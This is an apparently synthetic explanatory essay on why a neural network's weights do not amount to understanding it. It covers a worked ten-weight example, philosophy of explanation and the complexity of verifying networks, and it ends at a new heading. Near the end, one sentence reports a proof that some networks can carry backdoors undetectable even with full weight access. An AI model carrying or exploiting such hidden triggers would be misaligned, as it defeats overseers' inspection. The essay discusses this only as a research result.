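# Why knowing a neural network's weights does not amount to understanding its behaviour

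## What a network's weights are, and what they leave open

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a stretch of text, into an output through many simple arithmetic steps. The numbers that govern those steps are the network's weights, also called parameters. A training procedure sets them through many small adjustments, so engineers do not choose them one by one. The trained weights and the plan for combining them determine every output the network can compute. Yet people who have all the weights often cannot say what the network will do across some range of inputs, or why. Researchers disagree about what these people are missing and what would count as supplying it.

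Anyone can download all 2.8 trillion weights of Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a large language model from July 2026. A table on the company's page for the model lists design details such as its 93 layers and its 896 "expert" sub-networks, of which 16 run for each piece of text. To show what the model can do, however, the page gives its scores on more than forty tests, such as 67.5 on a set of coding tasks called DeepSWE. People got those scores by running the model and marking its answers. The second International AI Safety Report, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, states that the way such models come to behave "is often difficult to predict, even for developers".

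Lillicrap and Kording, a machine-learning researcher and a neuroscientist, made this complaint before models of this size existed. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), they observed that the weights and elementary operations of a trained network describe it completely, but that neither researcher nor anyone they knew felt they grasped how the processing works.

### From weights to outputs

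A network's architecture specifies how many units it has, which units feed into which, and the order of calculation, but not the values of the weights. An architecture therefore defines a family of functions, and each setting of the weights determines one function in that family.

A typical unit multiplies each number coming into it by a weight and adds up the results. Designers apply a nonlinear function between layers of units, because without one the stacked layers would compute only another weighted sum, which a single layer could do. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A network that chooses among answers ends by computing a score for each possible answer, called its logit, and picks the answer with the highest logit. One run from an input to an output is called a forward pass.

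Training usually begins with random weights. A program runs the network on examples, measures how wrong the outputs are with a single number called the loss, and works out for every weight whether raising or lowering it would reduce that loss. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes this last step, backpropagation, as calculating the partial derivative of the error with respect to each parameter. The program then changes the weights slightly in the directions that reduce the loss, and repeats the process. No one ever writes down what a particular weight is for. Lillicrap and Kording note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that training produces millions of weights.

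### Ten weights, worked through

A network with ten weights is small enough to follow in full. One such network comes from *AlgZoo*, a set of tiny networks that the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit working on the theory of AI alignment, offers as test cases for explaining networks completely. The network takes in two numbers, x₀ and then x₁, and should output the position of the smaller. ARC's researchers chose its weights by hand after studying a trained network of the same shape, which gets roughly 1 pair in 13,000 wrong.

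The network is recurrent: it takes its inputs one at a time and carries a short memory, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Here the hidden state is a pair of numbers that starts at (0, 0). The weights come in three groups:

- the input weights (+1, −1), which multiply each incoming number;
- the hidden weights [[−1, +1], [+1, −1]], which multiply the previous hidden state;
- the output weights [[+1, −1], [−1, +1]], which turn the final hidden state into two logits, one for each position.

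At each step the network adds the contribution of the incoming number to the contribution of the old hidden state, then applies ReLU.

For the input (3, 5), the first number contributes 3 × (+1, −1) = (3, −3), and ReLU leaves (3, 0). The hidden weights turn (3, 0) into (−3, 3). The second number adds (5, −5), giving (2, −2), and ReLU leaves (2, 0). The output weights turn that into the logits (2, −2). The first logit is higher, so the network correctly picks the first position, where the 3 is. For (−1, −4), the hidden state becomes (0, 1) and then (0, 3), the logits are (−3, 3), and the network correctly picks the second position, where the −4 is.

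Further runs would add further correct answers without ever reaching all pairs. Algebra reaches them. Leave x₀ and x₁ as letters, and the hidden state after the first number is

h₁ = (ReLU(x₀), ReLU(−x₀)).

For any number z, ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. If z is positive, the first term is z and the second is zero; if z is negative, the first is zero and the second is −z, which the minus sign turns back into z. The hidden weights take exactly this difference, in both directions, so they turn h₁ into (−x₀, x₀). ReLU discards negative numbers, yet x₀ has come through intact, sign included, because one unit holds it when it is positive and the other when it is negative. Adding the second number's contribution, (x₁, −x₁), and applying ReLU gives

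h₂ = (ReLU(x₁ − x₀), ReLU(x₀ − x₁)).

The output weights take the difference in both directions once more, the same identity applies, and

logits = (x₁ − x₀, x₀ − x₁).

When x₁ is larger, the first logit is positive and the second negative, so the network picks x₀ as the smaller number. When x₀ is larger, it picks x₁. If the two are equal, both logits are zero and neither number is smaller. Because the network subtracts one number from the other, it is right for every unequal pair of real numbers.

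### Three things one might know

A person might simply have the ten numbers. It is possible to memorise them without ever having heard of ReLU.

With the architecture as well as the weights, and enough time, a person might be able to calculate the network's output for any single pair, such as (3, 5). That calculation would not show whether the network ever gets a pair wrong.

Or a person might know that it never does, and why. This fact is not one of the ten numbers. The architecture and weights alone determine it, but someone had to derive it, using an identity about ReLU that is not one of the weights.

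The difference matters most when the general claim is false. A network's *behaviour* is the whole pattern of its outputs across its possible inputs, and a *class of inputs* is a set with a shared property, such as "all pairs whose second number is larger". Suppose we change one of the ten weights, the top-left hidden weight, from −1 to −½. The altered network still answers correctly on (3, 5) and (−1, −4), and whenever the first number is negative. On (4, 3.5), though, its logits are (1, −1), so it wrongly points to the 4. The algebra above shows that it fails on exactly one class of inputs, the pairs in which the first number is positive and the second lies between three-quarters of the first and the first itself.

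We can't say how often the altered network fails without knowing the *input distribution*, the probability with which each input occurs. If both numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it errs on one pair in eight. If both come independently from a standard bell curve centred on zero, it errs on about one in 44. If the first number is always negative, it never errs. The weights are the same in all three cases, and we can't tell from them which case the network will meet.

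A *complete description* of a network specifies its architecture and weights, which together are enough to calculate every output. The same behaviour can have many complete descriptions. In the original network, for example, doubling the two input weights and halving the four output weights changes six of the ten numbers but leaves every output the same.

A *compression* is a shorter description that lets one recover the original exactly (lossless) or approximately (lossy). "The logits are x₁ − x₀ and x₀ − x₁" is a lossless compression of what this network computes. "It points to the smaller number" is lossy because it gives the network's answer for every input but not the sizes of the logits.

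A *faithful explanation* of a network can mean one that matches what the network does or one that matches how the network does it. Suppose someone explains the ten-weight network by saying that it sorts the two numbers and reports where the smaller one was. This explanation gets every answer right, but it is wrong about how the network works, because the calculation uses only a subtraction and has no sorting step.

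### The same gaps in larger networks

One person can go from a list of ten weights to a calculation to a proof in a few minutes. With thousands of weights, someone can have the list without being able to do the calculation, or do the calculation without finding a proof. In November 2026 several researchers measured these gaps, following up a report from MIT that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, could identify what small networks do from their printed weights alone.

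Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, trained networks to predict death within a month in simulated patients with a brain haemorrhage. They planted at most one artificial pattern in each network's data, such as a risk that rises once a certain laboratory value passes 6, and asked Astra what each network computes. Given 353 weights and no tools, Astra recovered the planted pattern in all 12 runs. With 3,457 weights, it still found the threshold, but it found an interaction between two laboratory values in only one of three runs, and its estimates of that interaction's strength ranged from zero to more than double the true value. In its failed replies, Astra wrote that it could not do the numerical sweep it had planned. It had calculated the network's slope around one midpoint patient and applied it to all patients.

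With a calculator, Astra recovered the pattern in all 39 runs, on networks of up to 38,401 weights. In some of those runs, Astra could use the calculator only to get the network's predictions, without access to the weights, and the results were just as good. The earlier obstacle was therefore calculation, and once Astra could calculate, the weights added nothing measurable. But these were smooth networks with at most 20 inputs, which are unusually easy to survey by experiment. Astra also produced only a simplified formula that closely matched the network's outputs, which is well short of a derivation. *Weight Oracles (2026)* reports a similar bottleneck for small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. A language model trained to reproduce their forward passes from their weights succeeded only when the researchers split the work into separate operations.

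Without a calculator, a reader of weights tends to recover the parts that are easiest to see. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, trained networks of about 17,000 weights on games that included a version of Whac-A-Mole. From the raw weights, Astra named that game in all three runs and located its nine holes. But it got the central action wrong, describing the player as collecting moles by stepping on them, when the player actually hits a mole by choosing the "do nothing" move. Much of what Astra recovered is in the first layer of weights, where a person can also see it using a simple heat map.

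People and AI models that examine a network's weights can end up guessing at what the weights leave open. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the middle layers of three small language models, one trained on English, one on Japanese in Roman letters and one on Python code. Claude answered "English" in all 15 runs, although in the same runs it correctly identified a component that copies earlier text.

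In one case, however, Goworek and colleagues found that language models could work out a network's behaviour from its weights. The network plays the video game Breakout, and Astra had written its weights itself, apparently by planning a strategy and then translating it into numbers. Only 815 of the 20,486 weights are not zero. Two language models were told to analyse the weights without running the network, and each wrote a Python program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states the researchers tried. ARC's ten-weight network is easy to understand for much the same reason, which is that somebody had a design before there were any weights. Training starts without such a design, and it is disputed whether it produces anything that deserves to be called one.

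There are five main views of what would count as explaining a trained network. One is that the complete description already explains it, and that any feeling that something is missing comes from the human reader. Another is that explaining means compressing, so people understand a network to the extent that they can state what it computes in fewer words or symbols. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out from a network's internals what algorithm it has learned, mostly want to know what the parts are, what each does, and how their organisation produces the behaviour. Lillicrap and Kording look instead to the training process, since people can understand an architecture, a learning rule and a loss function even when they can't understand the resulting weights. The least hopeful view is that a large network may have no short and faithful explanation at all, so researchers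 have to study it from the top down, by looking for regularities in its behaviour.

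## The view that a complete description already explains

Some people hold that anyone who can calculate a network's output from its weights already has an explanation of that output. This view is based on a serious theory of explanation and holds up better against the standard objections than one might expect, though it can sound like a way of dodging the question.

### Explaining by deducing

In the 1940s the philosopher Carl Hempel proposed that to explain something is to deduce it, a view known as the covering-law account. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, the premises must be true, the thing to be explained must follow from them logically, and at least one premise must be a law of nature that the deduction needs. Newton's laws, together with the masses of Mars and the Sun and their present positions and velocities,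 entail where Mars will be next year, so on this account they explain why it is there then. Hempel thought such a deduction gives understanding because it shows the event "was to be expected".

A forward pass fits this pattern well. For the ten-weight network with input (3, 5), the particular facts are the weights and the two numbers, the general premise is the rule for updating the hidden state, and the conclusion is that the network points to the first position. The rule is arithmetic, not a law of nature. If a law is required, then for a network running on a real machine we can add the premise that chips of this kind do arithmetic correctly, which is about as lawlike as anything in engineering. In one way the fit is better than for Mars, because the weights in a file are exact, whereas astronomers measure masses and positions with some error.

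Language models usually pick each word at random, using probabilities that the forward pass computes, so the weights and the preceding text entail the probabilities but not the word. Hempel accepted statistical explanations only for highly probable events, which would leave a model's unlikely words unexplained. Wesley Salmon, another philosopher of science, argued that we understand the unlikely results of a chance process just as well as the likely ones. We may not need to choose between these views here, because a computer's random numbers normally come from a deterministic program. If we add that program's starting number to the premises, we can deduce the word.

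In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect, now called Laplace's demon, that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could calculate the whole future from them. Although nobody expects to do this for the physical world, a person with a large enough computer can come close to doing it for a neural network whose weights they know.

An example from an online discussion of interpretability suggests why a complete description might be enough. Suppose a seventeenth-century scholar reads a frame-by-frame account of a moving Toyota Corolla. If the scholar already understands how a spark forms between two pieces of metal and knows that petrol ignites and expands, the account should eventually convince them that the car can move as it does. The remaining difficulty is keeping the whole account in mind at once. Similarly, a network's elementary steps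 are mostly additions and multiplications, so a patient reader could follow the full trace of a calculation and find no step to doubt.

In *What does it mean to 'understand' what a neural network is doing?*, a 2016 talk, the psychologist Tal Yarkoni criticised what he called the "mysterian" view, that we still understand very little about what networks learn. He found this view surprising because the people who express it plainly understand an enormous amount about the systems they study. He also found it troubling because, if they are right, there is little reason to expect that we will do better later. Yarkoni only partly supports the idea that a complete description is enough, though. He recommended that researchers largely set aside the question of what information a network contains and study architectures and algorithms, which would be unnecessary if the weights already explained everything.

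### Deductions that explain nothing

Most philosophers no longer accept Hempel's account as it stands, because some deductions meet its conditions but don't explain anything. We can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the flagpole's height and the angle of the Sun, and this explains the shadow's length. We can also deduce the flagpole's height from the shadow's length and the angle of the Sun, but the shadow is not why the flagpole is that tall.

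The same thing happens in the ten-weight network. If the second number was 5 and the first logit is 2, then the first number must have been 3. That deduction is valid and uses the same weights and arithmetic, but the logit does not explain why someone typed in a 3. This problem is easy to fix for networks because an architecture specifies the order of calculation, so we can require explanations to follow that order.

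A second kind of counterexample concerns irrelevant premises, which Salmon called "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). All samples of table salt that a witch has hexed with her wand dissolve in water. This is true without exception, and we can deduce from it that a particular hexed sample dissolved, but the hex doesn't explain why it dissolved.

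Complete descriptions of networks contain many irrelevant details, like the hex in the hexed salt example. On the input (3, 5), the second hidden unit is zero after both steps, so four of the ten weights only multiply a zero. We could set those four to anything and the output would stay the same. In Kimi K3, most of the expert sub-networks don't run for any given piece of text, so a deduction that includes every weight includes many that were never used. Here too, we can leave out whatever made no contribution. It is harder to know what to do about details that help produce the output but don't seem to matter.

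### Putnam's peg

The philosopher Hilary Putnam described a board with two holes, a square one 1 inch on each side and a round one 1 inch across. A rigid cubical peg, 15/16 of an inch on each side, goes through the square hole but not the round one. The obvious geometrical explanation is that the peg's face is about 1.33 inches from corner to corner, which is too wide for the round hole, and neither the peg nor the board gives way. In principle, someone could also deduce the result from the positions of all the particles in the peg and the board and the forces between them.

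Putnam accepted that deduction as correct but denied that it explains anything. Lugg's *Putnam on reductionism* reports his reason, which was that an explanation must bring out the relevant features of a situation and not bury them in irrelevant information. Haug's *Abstraction, Multiple Realizability, and the Explanatory Value of Omitting Irrelevant Details* discusses a later passage in which Putnam added that the geometrical explanation would be just as correct if the peg consisted of some continuous rigid substance instead of molecules; the deduction from particles, by contrast, covers only the one peg.

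The version of the ten-weight network with doubled input weights and halved output weights is like a second peg. Someone who works through (3, 5) with each list of weights gets the logits (2, −2) both times, through different arithmetic. Neither calculation shows that both networks subtract the first number from the second, which is why they agree on this input and all others.

Lugg points out a simple way to resist Putnam. One can still hold that deducing a fact explains it, and deny that an explanation has to be revealing. The particle-level account would then explain the peg's behaviour without being revealing.

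Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, gives a fuller defence. Saying that a peg is green does not explain why it fits a square hole, because the colour plays no causal part. The peg's particles do play a part, so an account of them explains the fit even if it gives more detail than we want. Sober also thinks that we sometimes want the details. If cigarette smoke contained one of two carcinogens, and one was stronger than the other, "the patient smoked" would be the more general explanation of a patient's cancer, but a doctor might learn more from hearing which carcinogen the patient had inhaled. Sober concludes that the choice between a broad explanation and a detailed one is a matter of taste.

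The altered ten-weight network, which gets (4, 3.5) wrong, supports Sober's view. To understand why it fails, a person needs to know the one weight that differs from the original. The general explanation of the original network, that it subtracts, does not explain the error.

Haug argues that the choice between explanations is not a matter of taste. When a very loud utterance of the word "shatter" breaks a wine glass, an explanation that cites the sound's pitch and intensity is better than one that also cites the word's meaning. Similarly, whether the peg fits the hole depends on a side length, a diameter and the rigidity of the materials. The particle description adds quantities, such as the types of chemical bond and the angles between them, that play no part in explaining why the peg doesn't fit. People could discover and confirm that such pegs don't fit such holes without any idea of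 what pegs are made of. Haug thinks this would be true even if only one material existed.

The wine glass case is not quite like the peg case, because the meaning of the word does nothing to the glass, whereas the bonds keep the peg rigid. Still, Haug gives a good reason to think that leaving out the particles makes an explanation better in one respect, and he claims no more than that. It doesn't follow that the particle account fails to explain.

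### Martians and black boxes

Dennett (1981) argued in *True Believers* that someone who has only a detailed physical description can miss a fact about the world. Following a suggestion of Robert Nozick's, he imagined Martians who predict everything people do from particle physics. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and they predict every movement of his fingers on the telephone and every vibration of his vocal cords. If they did not see that countless other movements, by him or by someone else, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market, Dennett says, they would have missed a real pattern. Similarly, he says, nobody understands engines without realising that differently built spark plugs would work in the same sockets.

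In a second scene, a Martian and a human compete at prediction. Mrs Gardner answers the telephone and learns that someone is bringing the boss home within the hour and will pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating the whole journey, including the moment when the car slows at a junction and avoids a collision, so the human's success looks like magic to the Martian.

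Dennett himself noticed a flaw in this story. A Martian who makes a bet with a human is already treating that human as someone with beliefs and desires, so it can't lack the concepts it would need to see the pattern. A second flaw is that the Martians could calculate what would have happened if the broker's fingers had moved differently, and if they did this often enough, they would find that which fingers moved made no difference to the market. Dennett's example shows that it is possible to predict every event without noticing what the events have in common, but it leaves open whether a sufficiently powerful predictor could also work out the common pattern.

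A later fable is closer to the case of neural networks, because the people in it have complete access to two computers. *Two Black Boxes* (Dennett, 1992) describes two boxes connected by a wire. Box A has two buttons, *a* and *b*, and box B has a red, a green and an amber light. Button *a* makes the red light flash, and button *b* the green one. Scientists tap the wire and find that each press sends a different string of 10,000 bits. They open box B and find an ordinary computer with a huge program and database. They can trace the billions of steps from any given string to the light it turns on, so no single case is mysterious. But they can't predict which light a new string will turn on without running it through the box. When they change even one bit in a string, the amber light almost always comes on.

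Eventually the two programmers who built the boxes explain that each one contains a large database of facts and a program for drawing conclusions from them. Button *a* sends an English sentence that is true according to box A's database, and button *b* sends a false one. Box B checks the sentence against its own database and flashes red for true, green for false and amber for anything that isn't well-formed English, which includes almost every string that someone has tampered with. Now anybody can write a string that makes box B flash red, such as the code for "Whales don't fly".

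The scientists had known the cause of every flash they traced, but not how to recognise or produce new red strings, or why *a* always came with a red flash. The two databases agree because their programmers filled them with truths about the same world, and tracing a single string through box B would not reveal that.

Dennett grants that some enormously complicated property of the bits, defined without reference to truth, would also separate red strings from green ones. He denies only that anyone could state it compactly or use it to generate examples. This is a large concession, because it means the complete description does fix the pattern. The short explanation is also slightly wrong, because the databases contain some errors and about once in a billion trials button *a* produces green. To explain one of those flashes, the scientists would have to go back to the trace.

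### Seeing what follows without calculating

The philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks argue that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise, in qualitative terms, what characteristically follows from it without doing exact calculations. Chirimuuta (2018) describes this criterion in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience* and notes that it builds on remarks by the physicists Heisenberg and Feynman. An oracle that gave correct predictions and nothing else would fail this test. Chirimuuta also cites the theoretical neuroscientists Gao and Ganguli, who apply a similar standard to the brain. They would not want to say that they understood how the brain produces behaviour if they could predict that behaviour only with a detailed simulation.

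The ten-weight network passes the test once we know that its first logit is x₁ − x₀ and its second is x₀ − x₁. We can see immediately that adding 100 to both inputs changes neither logit, and that the logits move further apart as the inputs do. With only the list of weights, we would have to do arithmetic to discover either fact.

This criterion has a weakness, which is that it depends on the reader. Hubert and Malfatti (2023) note in *Towards Ideal Understanding* that a theory can be intelligible to one scientist and not to another, and they think de Regt's later work puts too much weight on practical skill. Someone who believes that complete descriptions explain can take this to suggest that a puzzled reader merely lacks the skill. De Regt and Dieks can accept this and still reply that scientists need theories to be intelligible in order to use them. Their criterion therefore explains well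 why people want more than the weights, but it can't show that the weights leave anything unexplained for every possible reader.

In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) grant that one could write out a language model as a single giant mathematical function, but say that the function alone would be useless as a genuine explanation of what the model does in specific contexts. They also warn against the "Re-description Fallacy" of trying to settle what a model can do by pointing out that it only predicts the next word or only multiplies matrices.

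The warning seems right. "It multiplies matrices" was just as true of the model before training, when its weights were random and its output was gibberish, so the phrase can't explain anything that training changed. The complete function does distinguish the trained model from the untrained one, and it entails what the model computes in each specific context. But Millière and Buckner want to know about causes, which they understand, following James Woodward, as things that would change the result if someone altered them. A complete description lets us test any alteration by changing a number and calculating again, but it gives us no idea which of the billions of possible alterations are worth trying.

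### What each side has to concede

Another reply to all of these arguments is that rigidity, share orders and true sentences matter to us because we have certain interests and can't calculate very much. A being with unlimited computing power would need no shortcuts, so it would miss nothing.

Dennett anticipated this. He agreed that we can choose whether to look for a pattern, but held that it is an objective fact whether predictions based on the pattern succeed. An example that Hubert and Malfatti take from the philosopher Christoph Kelp raises another doubt. A person might explain a cannonball's fall by Newton's law of gravitation, and also by the conservation of energy, without realising that the second explanation follows from the first. Kelp concludes that the fullest understanding requires knowing how the facts connect as well as what they are.

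A being with unlimited computing power could presumably work out the connections too, but its understanding would come from what it had deduced from the weights. People who have the same weights have not made those deductions.

The critics should admit that a complete description explains individual outputs in Hempel's sense, if the deduction follows the order of calculation and leaves out weights that don't affect the output. If someone asks why the ten-weight network gave the logits (2, −2) for (3, 5), the arithmetic is a proper answer, though it may be more detailed than they wanted. It may be the only answer available for an odd failure, like the one on (4, 3.5).

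Hempel's account supports the view less well when we ask about behaviour as a whole. He meant it to cover general regularities as well as single events, and he required the regularity itself to be the conclusion of the deduction. To explain in his sense why the ten-weight network is right about every unequal pair, we need an argument with the weights among its premises and that general statement as its conclusion. Running the network, even a billion times, gives only individual outputs. For ten weights, a few lines of algebra complete the argument, but nobody has a similar argument for the general behaviour of a model the size of Kimi K3.

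## Why a list of weights does not answer questions about classes of input

It is hard to get from a list of weights to a general statement about what the network does, for four reasons. There are too many possible inputs to run them all, the effect of each weight changes from one input to another, many details of the list make no difference to behaviour, and the weights do not define the classes of input people ask about.

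### Too many inputs

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, and we consider only prompts of exactly 1,000 tokens, a page or two of text. Each position can hold any of the 100,000 tokens, so there are 100,000^1000 = 10^5000 possible prompts. A trillion computers, each running a trillion prompts a second since the Big Bang, would have run fewer than 10^42 of them.

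Narrowing the question to one kind of prompt barely helps, because even if only one prompt in 10^1000 asks for medical advice, 10^4000 such prompts remain. Each forward pass gives the output for only one of them, so nobody can run the model on every such prompt to show that it always behaves a certain way. Testing a sample can give a good estimate of how often a behaviour occurs under a given input distribution, but it can't show that the behaviour never occurs.

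The same problem arises in networks with very few inputs. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied 45 small networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance to another aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to "strong right". Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues thought this insufficient because the inputs vary continuously and a fault could lie between the tested points.

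A general question can still be answerable when the number of possible inputs is huge. The ten-weight network has infinitely many, and a few lines of algebra covered them all. For similar reasons, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah regards weights as the way to understand a network despite the size of its input space. But the algebra gets much harder as networks grow.

### A different formula in each region

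For any input, each ReLU in a network is either on (it passes its number through) or off (it outputs zero). Once we know which ReLUs are on, only weighted sums are left, and we can multiply them out into a single formula. Inputs that share an on/off pattern form a region. Within a region the network is linear, meaning that its outputs are weighted sums of its inputs (plus a constant, in networks that add one). The formula may differ between regions.

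The ten-weight network applies ReLU to two units at each of two steps, so there are 2⁴ = 16 conceivable patterns of active and inactive units. Only four occur, depending on whether the first number is positive and whether the second is larger than the first. The algebra was short because the first logit is x₁ − x₀ in all four.

The altered network, in which the top-left hidden weight is −½ instead of −1, has five regions and three different formulas. The effect of that one change depends on where the input falls:

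| Inputs | Example | Original logits | Altered logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number negative | (−1, −4) | (−3, 3) | (−3, 3) |
| First number positive, second below half of it | (4, 1) | (−3, 3) | (−3, 3) |
| First number positive, second between half of it and all of it | (4, 3.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) | (1, −1) |
| First number positive, second larger | (4, 6) | (2, −2) | (4, −4) |

When the first number is negative, the altered weight multiplies a zero, so its value doesn't matter. On (4, 1) it multiplies a 4, but the unit it feeds stays off. On (4, 3.5) the change switches that unit on and the network gives the wrong answer. On (4, 6) the unit was already on, and the change doubles the logits without affecting the answer. The effect of this weight therefore depends on which region the input is in, and the other weights help to determine where the regions are.

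With four ReLUs, a person can go through the regions by hand. ARC has also published a 432-weight network trained to find the second-largest of ten numbers. It runs 16 units for ten steps, which makes 160 ReLUs and allows up to 2^160 on/off patterns, or about 10^48.

Most of those patterns probably never occur. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, proved that under certain conditions a network with random weights has far fewer regions on average than the maximum. For a network with N neurons and d inputs, where d is smaller than N, the average is at most roughly N^d/d!, regardless of the number of layers. They then trained networks on images of handwritten digits, counted the regions in two-dimensional planes through the input space, and found that the counts changed little during training. By the formula, a network with 60 neurons should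 have about 1,800 regions in such a plane, compared with 2^60 conceivable patterns.

The slices offer limited reassurance because they have only two dimensions, while an image of a digit has 784 pixels. When a network has more inputs than neurons, Hanin and Rolnick's theorem gives no better limit than 2^N regions for N neurons. Even for ten inputs and 160 neurons, their estimate is about 3 × 10^15 regions. (ARC's network reuses its weights at every step, which the theorem doesn't allow, so this figure only indicates the scale.) ARC's researchers explained the trained version of the ten-weight network by checking its six linear pieces one by one. They would not accept this approach for much deeper networks, because the number of regions would grow exponentially with depth and the explanation would become far longer than the list of weights.

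### How hard general questions are

Going through the regions is only one method, and there might be a cleverer one. Katz and colleagues argued that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input in a given range can make a network produce an output in a given range. Proving that a network never gives some bad piece of advice requires solving this problem, because one has to show that no input produces that advice.

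NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a person can quickly check a proposed solution, whether or not there is a quick way to find one. RMF24's *AI i P kontra NP. Stawką bezpieczeństwo szyfrowania na świecie* gives the example of sudoku, where filling in the grid may take a long time but checking a finished grid takes a moment. "Quickly" means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be quickly translated into it. A quick method for one NP-complete problem would therefore give a quick method for every problem in NP.

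The proof for networks starts from a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, which was already known to be NP-complete. A puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to make each letter true or false so that every clause is true. Katz and colleagues turn the puzzle into a network as follows:

- Each letter becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not c" becomes 1 − c. (Some extra ReLUs keep the inputs very close to 0 or 1.)
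- Each clause becomes y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃), where the three q's are its terms. If all three are 0, then y = 0. If at least one is 1, the ReLU gives zero and y = 1.
- A final unit adds up the results for all the clauses.

If the puzzle has 50 clauses, the network can output 50 only if the puzzle has a solution. Every weight in this network is simple, and we know what every part is for because we just built it, but it is still hard to tell whether the network can ever output 50.

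Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired some gaps in the original argument. Their version shows that the difficulty lies in finding the right on/off pattern. Once that pattern is given, the rest is a linear programming problem, which computers solve quickly. The full problem stays hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights take only three different values.

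Most computer scientists think that no quick method exists for NP-complete problems, as RMF24 reports, but nobody has proved it. On 23 November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published proofs of an algebraic counterpart of this conjecture. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the proofs do not settle the original conjecture.

NP-completeness is a statement about the worst case. If the usual conjecture is right, no method is quick for every network, but a method could still be quick for the networks people actually train. The networks in the proof encode logic puzzles, and there is no particular reason why training on aircraft encounters should produce anything similar. (People can build hard cases on purpose, as the trading firm Jane Street did for a puzzle.)

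The ACAS Xu networks were much easier to check than the worst case. Each has 300 ReLUs, which allow 2^300 patterns, or about 10^90. The researchers' program, also called Reluplex, tries to avoid guessing whether a ReLU is on or off. Often, after it had guessed about 10% of them, the limits on the inputs determined the rest. It proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations where another aircraft is directly ahead, and one such proof took only 52,080 guesses in total for all 42. Reluplex also answered eight simpler test questions in at most 93 seconds each, while the best general-purpose solver answered only three of them within a four-hour limit.

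But Reluplex ran out of time on one network while checking whether the network ever advises a strong turn when the two aircraft are far apart in height. The networks are also tiny, with five inputs each. The results show that worst-case theorems don't rule out proofs about trained networks, but not that such proofs are feasible for large ones.

Another approach is to find and study only the small part of the network responsible for a behaviour, which researchers call a circuit. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyses how hard it is to find circuits in plain layered networks. One problem is to decide whether some set of at most, say, 20 neurons can reproduce the network's output on its own. For a single input, this is NP-complete. For all possible inputs, it belongs to a class that researchers believe is harder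 still, because even checking a proposed circuit requires establishing that it works for every input. Finding circuits remains hard even if the network is shallow or an approximately smallest circuit is acceptable. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (2024), argues that being able to see and alter everything in a network does not provide the shortcut people assume it does.

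*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example in which removing components one at a time fails to find the smallest set that preserves a network's output. Three components compute x₂, x₁ and x₁, where each x is 0 or 1, and the network outputs 1 if an odd number of the components are 1. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the output is always x₂, and the first component alone would produce it. But removing any single component makes the output wrong for some inputs, so the search stops with all three.

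Some more modest searches are quick. For example, Adolfi and colleagues give a method for finding a circuit that works on a given input and contains at least one neuron it needs, though it may also contain many useless ones. They think that popular circuit-finding methods succeed mainly at problems like this, which would explain why the resulting circuits often match the network on the tested inputs but not on others. They grant that trained networks might have structure that makes the harder problems easier, but say the evidence so far suggests otherwise.

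Hadad and colleagues' experiments support both sides of this. Despite the worst-case difficulty, they found circuits in small image-recognition networks that provably stay close to the full network's outputs throughout a small neighbourhood of given images. Circuits chosen by checking sampled inputs did much worse. For handwritten digits, only 19% stayed close throughout the neighbourhood. The proved circuits were only slightly larger, with about 16 neurons instead of 13, but each took about ten minutes to find instead of a third of a second. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current proof methods are limited for state-of-the-art models.

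The worst case is even harder for transformers. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, studied how hard it is to determine whether a given transformer encoder, a kind of transformer that reads a whole input at once, accepts any input at all. For the idealised encoders that theorists often study, no algorithm can answer this in every case. If the encoder's numbers have a fixed width, as they do on real hardware, an algorithm exists, but some versions of the question are provably harder than any problem in NP.

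Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, proved a similar result for transformers with fixed-precision numbers. Any general method for deciding whether such a transformer accepts any input at all, or whether two of them accept exactly the same inputs, will sometimes need memory that grows exponentially with the transformer's size. This doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture. However, the result is again about the worst case, and it covers inputs of every length, whereas real language models have a maximum length.

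*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some networks have properties nobody can find efficiently, even with all the weights.

### Details that make no difference

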